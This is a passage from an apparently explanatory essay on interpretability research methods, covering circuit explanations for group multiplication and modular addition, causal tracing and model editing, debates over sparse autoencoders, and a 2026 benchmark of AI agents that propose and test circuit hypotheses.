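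Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit has at least one neuron for each pair of corners, and that all of these neurons use the same line. For permutations of five objects, the commonly learned representation has a four-dimensional figure with five corners, so its circuit needs 25 neurons. The neglected representation has matrices of the same size but needs at least ten corners, so its circuit needs at least 100 neurons. This solves the puzzle Chughtai's team had left open, because it shows that networks learn representations in order of how many corners they need and that the order's apparent arbitrariness was a clue to the mechanism.

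To compare the explanations numerically, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes, and calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers. It then calculates the most that the real network's deviations from this ideal could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the deviations can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must get that input right.

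Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. Their own account guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as checking every input. The guarantee was near 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and 0 for most of the others. They could see that 45 of the networks departed from their account, because the neurons didn't share a line or some pairs of corners were missing.

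Although a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a guarantee of zero is weak evidence against one. Wu and colleagues say this is because turning an informal account into a program involves choices, and some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. They were also making those choices for a rival's account. The better reason to prefer their own account is that it explains both earlier sets of measurements and the preference that neither team had predicted, although it covers only about half of the networks.

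### Clocks and pizzas

The matrix account generalised an earlier result. Nanda and others had found that a network trained on addition modulo 113 places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. Chughtai's team showed that adding angles is a special case of multiplying matrices, and concluded that networks use the general method for every group the team tried.

A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks much like the original one often use a different method. Consider adding 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, where 8 lies at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies at 210 degrees. The numbers 0 and 2 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies at 30 degrees, directly opposite. All pairs that add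 up to 2 have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

The midpoint's distance from the centre is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha - \beta}{2}\right|$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two angles. For 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, it is zero, and the midpoint indicates no line at all. A network that works this way needs several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite on one are not opposite on another.

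Both the clock and pizza algorithms arrange numbers in a circle, so finding a circle doesn't show which one a network uses. A better test is whether the network's confidence drops when the two inputs are far apart on the circle, which should happen only with the pizza algorithm. According to *The Clock and the Pizza*, networks switch sharply from one algorithm to the other as their width and use of attention change, and they often run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. An explanation that is correct for one network may therefore be wrong for a slightly wider one.

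*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are versions of a more abstract one. Each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer gets support from every cluster. Similarly, you can identify a number from 0 to 11 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If this is correct, researchers who argued for the clock were right about the general method but committed too early to one way of carrying it out.

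It also makes modulo 53 a less clean control. Those evenly spaced sets are approximate cosets, so a network can do something similar to the coset algorithm even when the group has no exact cosets. The interventions still can't establish that a network uses the exact algorithm.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a method for locating facts in a language model. Researchers add noise to the name of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, until the model no longer gives the right city. They then restore the original activations one layer and position at a time, and record which restorations bring back the right answer. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers at the last token of the name had the largest effect. When Meng's team edited the weights of such a layer to insert a new fact, the model produced it, which seemed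 to confirm that the old fact was stored there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts where edits work. It didn't, and edits sometimes worked better in layers that tracing had not identified.

It was a mistake to infer that a fact should be changed at the layer where restoring activations brings it back. Successful restoration shows that the activations carry enough information for the later layers to answer. An edit only has to insert new information somewhere before the answer, and many layers can do that because every layer adds to the residual stream. For the same reason, a successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the layer held the original fact.

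*Does Localization Inform Editing?* lists three claims that a successful edit in a layer chosen by tracing doesn't establish: that edits work better where tracing effects are stronger, that changing the fact requires editing that layer, and that no other layer would be a better choice. Testing any of these requires editing layers that tracing marks as unimportant. Nobody had tested the simple rival hypothesis that any nearby layer would do, although the paper cites fourteen earlier works that used this general kind of editing to support claims about location.

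Their result doesn't refute the claim that middle layers store facts. It removes one of the main reasons for believing it.

### Commitment to a framework

Researchers can also commit too early to assumptions about what any explanation will look like. In 2024 Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, criticised what he called the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that every direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would be a complete description of a network.

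Smith accepted that researchers had found many linear features, but pointed out that no number of examples can show that a network does nothing else. He gave several ways the strong version could fail.

- A network might keep a count of how often it has repeated some internal step. The count would matter to the computation without corresponding to anything in the input or output, so a researcher who labels directions by the texts that activate them would probably misread it.
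- A network that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six directions. A large dictionary might learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and hide the fact that the network combines them.
- Some dispositions may have no representation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's example is a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. The tendency results from how the program searches for moves, and no part of the program states it.

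A researcher who predicts a "queen out early" feature in the chess program and can't find it might wrongly conclude that the program doesn't tend to bring its queen out early. The prediction was wrong only because it assumed that a stable behaviour needs its own variable.

Participants in the discussion of Smith's essay asked what experiment could refute the strong hypothesis, since its defenders can always reply that the remaining features are real but hard for people to understand. Smith agreed that the hypothesis was too vague to test properly. He later wrote that he should have been more confident that it was wrong. He worried that much of the field's talent had gone into one method whose more ambitious uses depended on the hypothesis.

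### What the negative results for sparse autoencoders show

In 2025, Smith's team published a test of that method. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts and evaluated them on kinds of prompt the probes hadn't seen. Some probes used the model's activations directly and others used a few sparse autoencoder latents. If latents correspond to the model's real concepts, a probe that relies on a few of them should pick up fewer accidental patterns and generalise better. The probes that used activations directly did better by a clear margin.

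Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that this experiment hardly tests the dictionary. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because the prediction also assumes that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. The Duhem–Quine thesis applies here too, since a failed prediction could be due to the dictionary or to that assumption. If the assumption is false, the experiment reveals a limit of interpretability in general and little about sparse autoencoders.

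Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, replied that a complete and clean decomposition should have done better, and that such a large gap suggested the dictionary hadn't found the right concept. He added that he had changed his mind because other practical tasks had also gone badly, dictionaries had problems such as absorption and missing features, and the successes were few and rather contrived.

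Marks is right about the single experiment, but as Nanda points out, it wasn't the only evidence. Tests with planted features, for example, show directly that dictionaries miss much of what is there, without assuming anything about how classifiers generalise. Marks accepted that anyone who had hoped for a complete catalogue should now expect less. He had never needed one, because he thought that if interpretability is going to be useful, rough and partial versions should be useful already.

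Another participant suggested that it would be fairer to test how well each method predicts something the model does, such as whether it will refuse. The model's own concept of "harmful intent" might differ slightly from the benchmark's, and an ordinary probe can fit the benchmark's version exactly. A dictionary of the model's real concepts should have the advantage in predicting its behavior.

By 2026, some defenders of sparse autoencoders had narrowed their claim, saying that the method suits finding concepts nobody has thought of but is a poor choice for concepts a researcher can already name. This narrower claim fits the evidence well, and it implies that a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder to check whether a predicted feature exists is using the method where it is weakest.

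Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give a reason for caution even about discovery. Using public dictionaries for Llama 3.1, they reproduced Anthropic's basic findings for Claude 3 Sonnet, including that amplifying a latent can steer the model's output. But the effects depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart. A researcher exploring a dictionary could easily label a latent too specifically and then find a steering strength that seems to confirm the label. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude, so applying their results to it requires assuming that different models have similar features.

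### How much to assume before looking

Anthropic's interpretability researchers favour exploring a network with few assumptions and forming hypotheses from what they find. Their study of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku supports this approach. They expected the model to improvise its rhymes, and a test designed around that expectation would have focused on the last word of the line and could have missed the plan at the line break. Stander's team found the cosets similarly, by looking at the raw numbers without deciding beforehand what they should be.

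Exploratory methods also rely on assumptions, though these are easier to overlook. A transcoder can only find sparse directions, and the first probes on Othello-GPT could only detect the colours that the researchers had chosen as labels.

The opposing view is that a detailed hypothesis is easier to refute, as the parity example showed for causal scrubbing. Chughtai's account of group multiplication benefited the field because it named a lookup table and a matrix product that Stander's team could look for. Their correction appeared ten months after the original paper. A vaguer claim, such as "the network exploits the structure of the group", would have been consistent with all three studies but taught researchers little.

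A researcher who explores thousands of latents and connects the ones that make sense will nearly always end up with a plausible account, whether or not the network works that way. Preregistration can't prevent this during exploration, but it can separate the results that suggested an account from those that test it.

In the group-multiplication case, the lack of a good comparison seems to have done more harm than the detail of the model. Chughtai's team had a detailed model but no rival to compare it with. Stander's team also had a rival model, but they worked out its predictions by argument, and some of their tests also succeeded on networks that worked differently. Researchers can avoid this by trying each planned test on a network known to use a different algorithm, which they can train in minutes for tasks this small. Nobody has such a network for most behaviours of a large language model,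 which is a reason to be less confident in detailed accounts of those behaviours.

Considering several candidate algorithms lets researchers see when the evidence fits more than one, before anyone builds on one of them. It doesn't guarantee that they can single one out, since different algorithms can match the same network under every intervention they try.

### AI agents that revise their hypotheses

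Some researchers now have AI agents do this guessing and testing, which lets them measure how well it works. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built 84 test cases from small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanation of each of the 163 components is on record.

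Their agent studies one component at a time. It looks at the component's activity, proposes a role, and writes down an intervention and the results that would support or refute the proposal. Then it runs the experiment and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "refuted", the agent receives the rejected claim and proposes another.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
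| Right type of role, out of five types | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Experiments that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The stronger models usually made reasonable first guesses based on what they had observed. They failed more often afterwards, when they planned tests that didn't cover the whole claim, wrote code that crashed, or finished without settling the question. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only about half of its code ran. Newer models may well make fewer coding errors, but a test that covers only part of a claim can still lead to the wrong conclusion even if its code runs correctly.

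The scores measure the entire cycle, so they don't isolate how much an agent gains from learning that its first idea was wrong. The design also reproduces a weakness of the human studies, because the agent moves on as soon as one hypothesis passes and doesn't have to compare it with a rival that might also have passed.

Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, using an explanation other researchers had published as the reference. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it described 8 of 10 components correctly, and with GPT-5.4 it described 6 correctly and 3 partly. When a circuit's explanation has been published, an agent may reproduce it from its training data instead of working it out. The team excluded the well-known IOI circuit from their benchmark for that reason. If a published explanation is wrong, an agent that repeats it will seem to have confirmed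 it independently, and a benchmark that uses it as the answer key will mark the agent correct.
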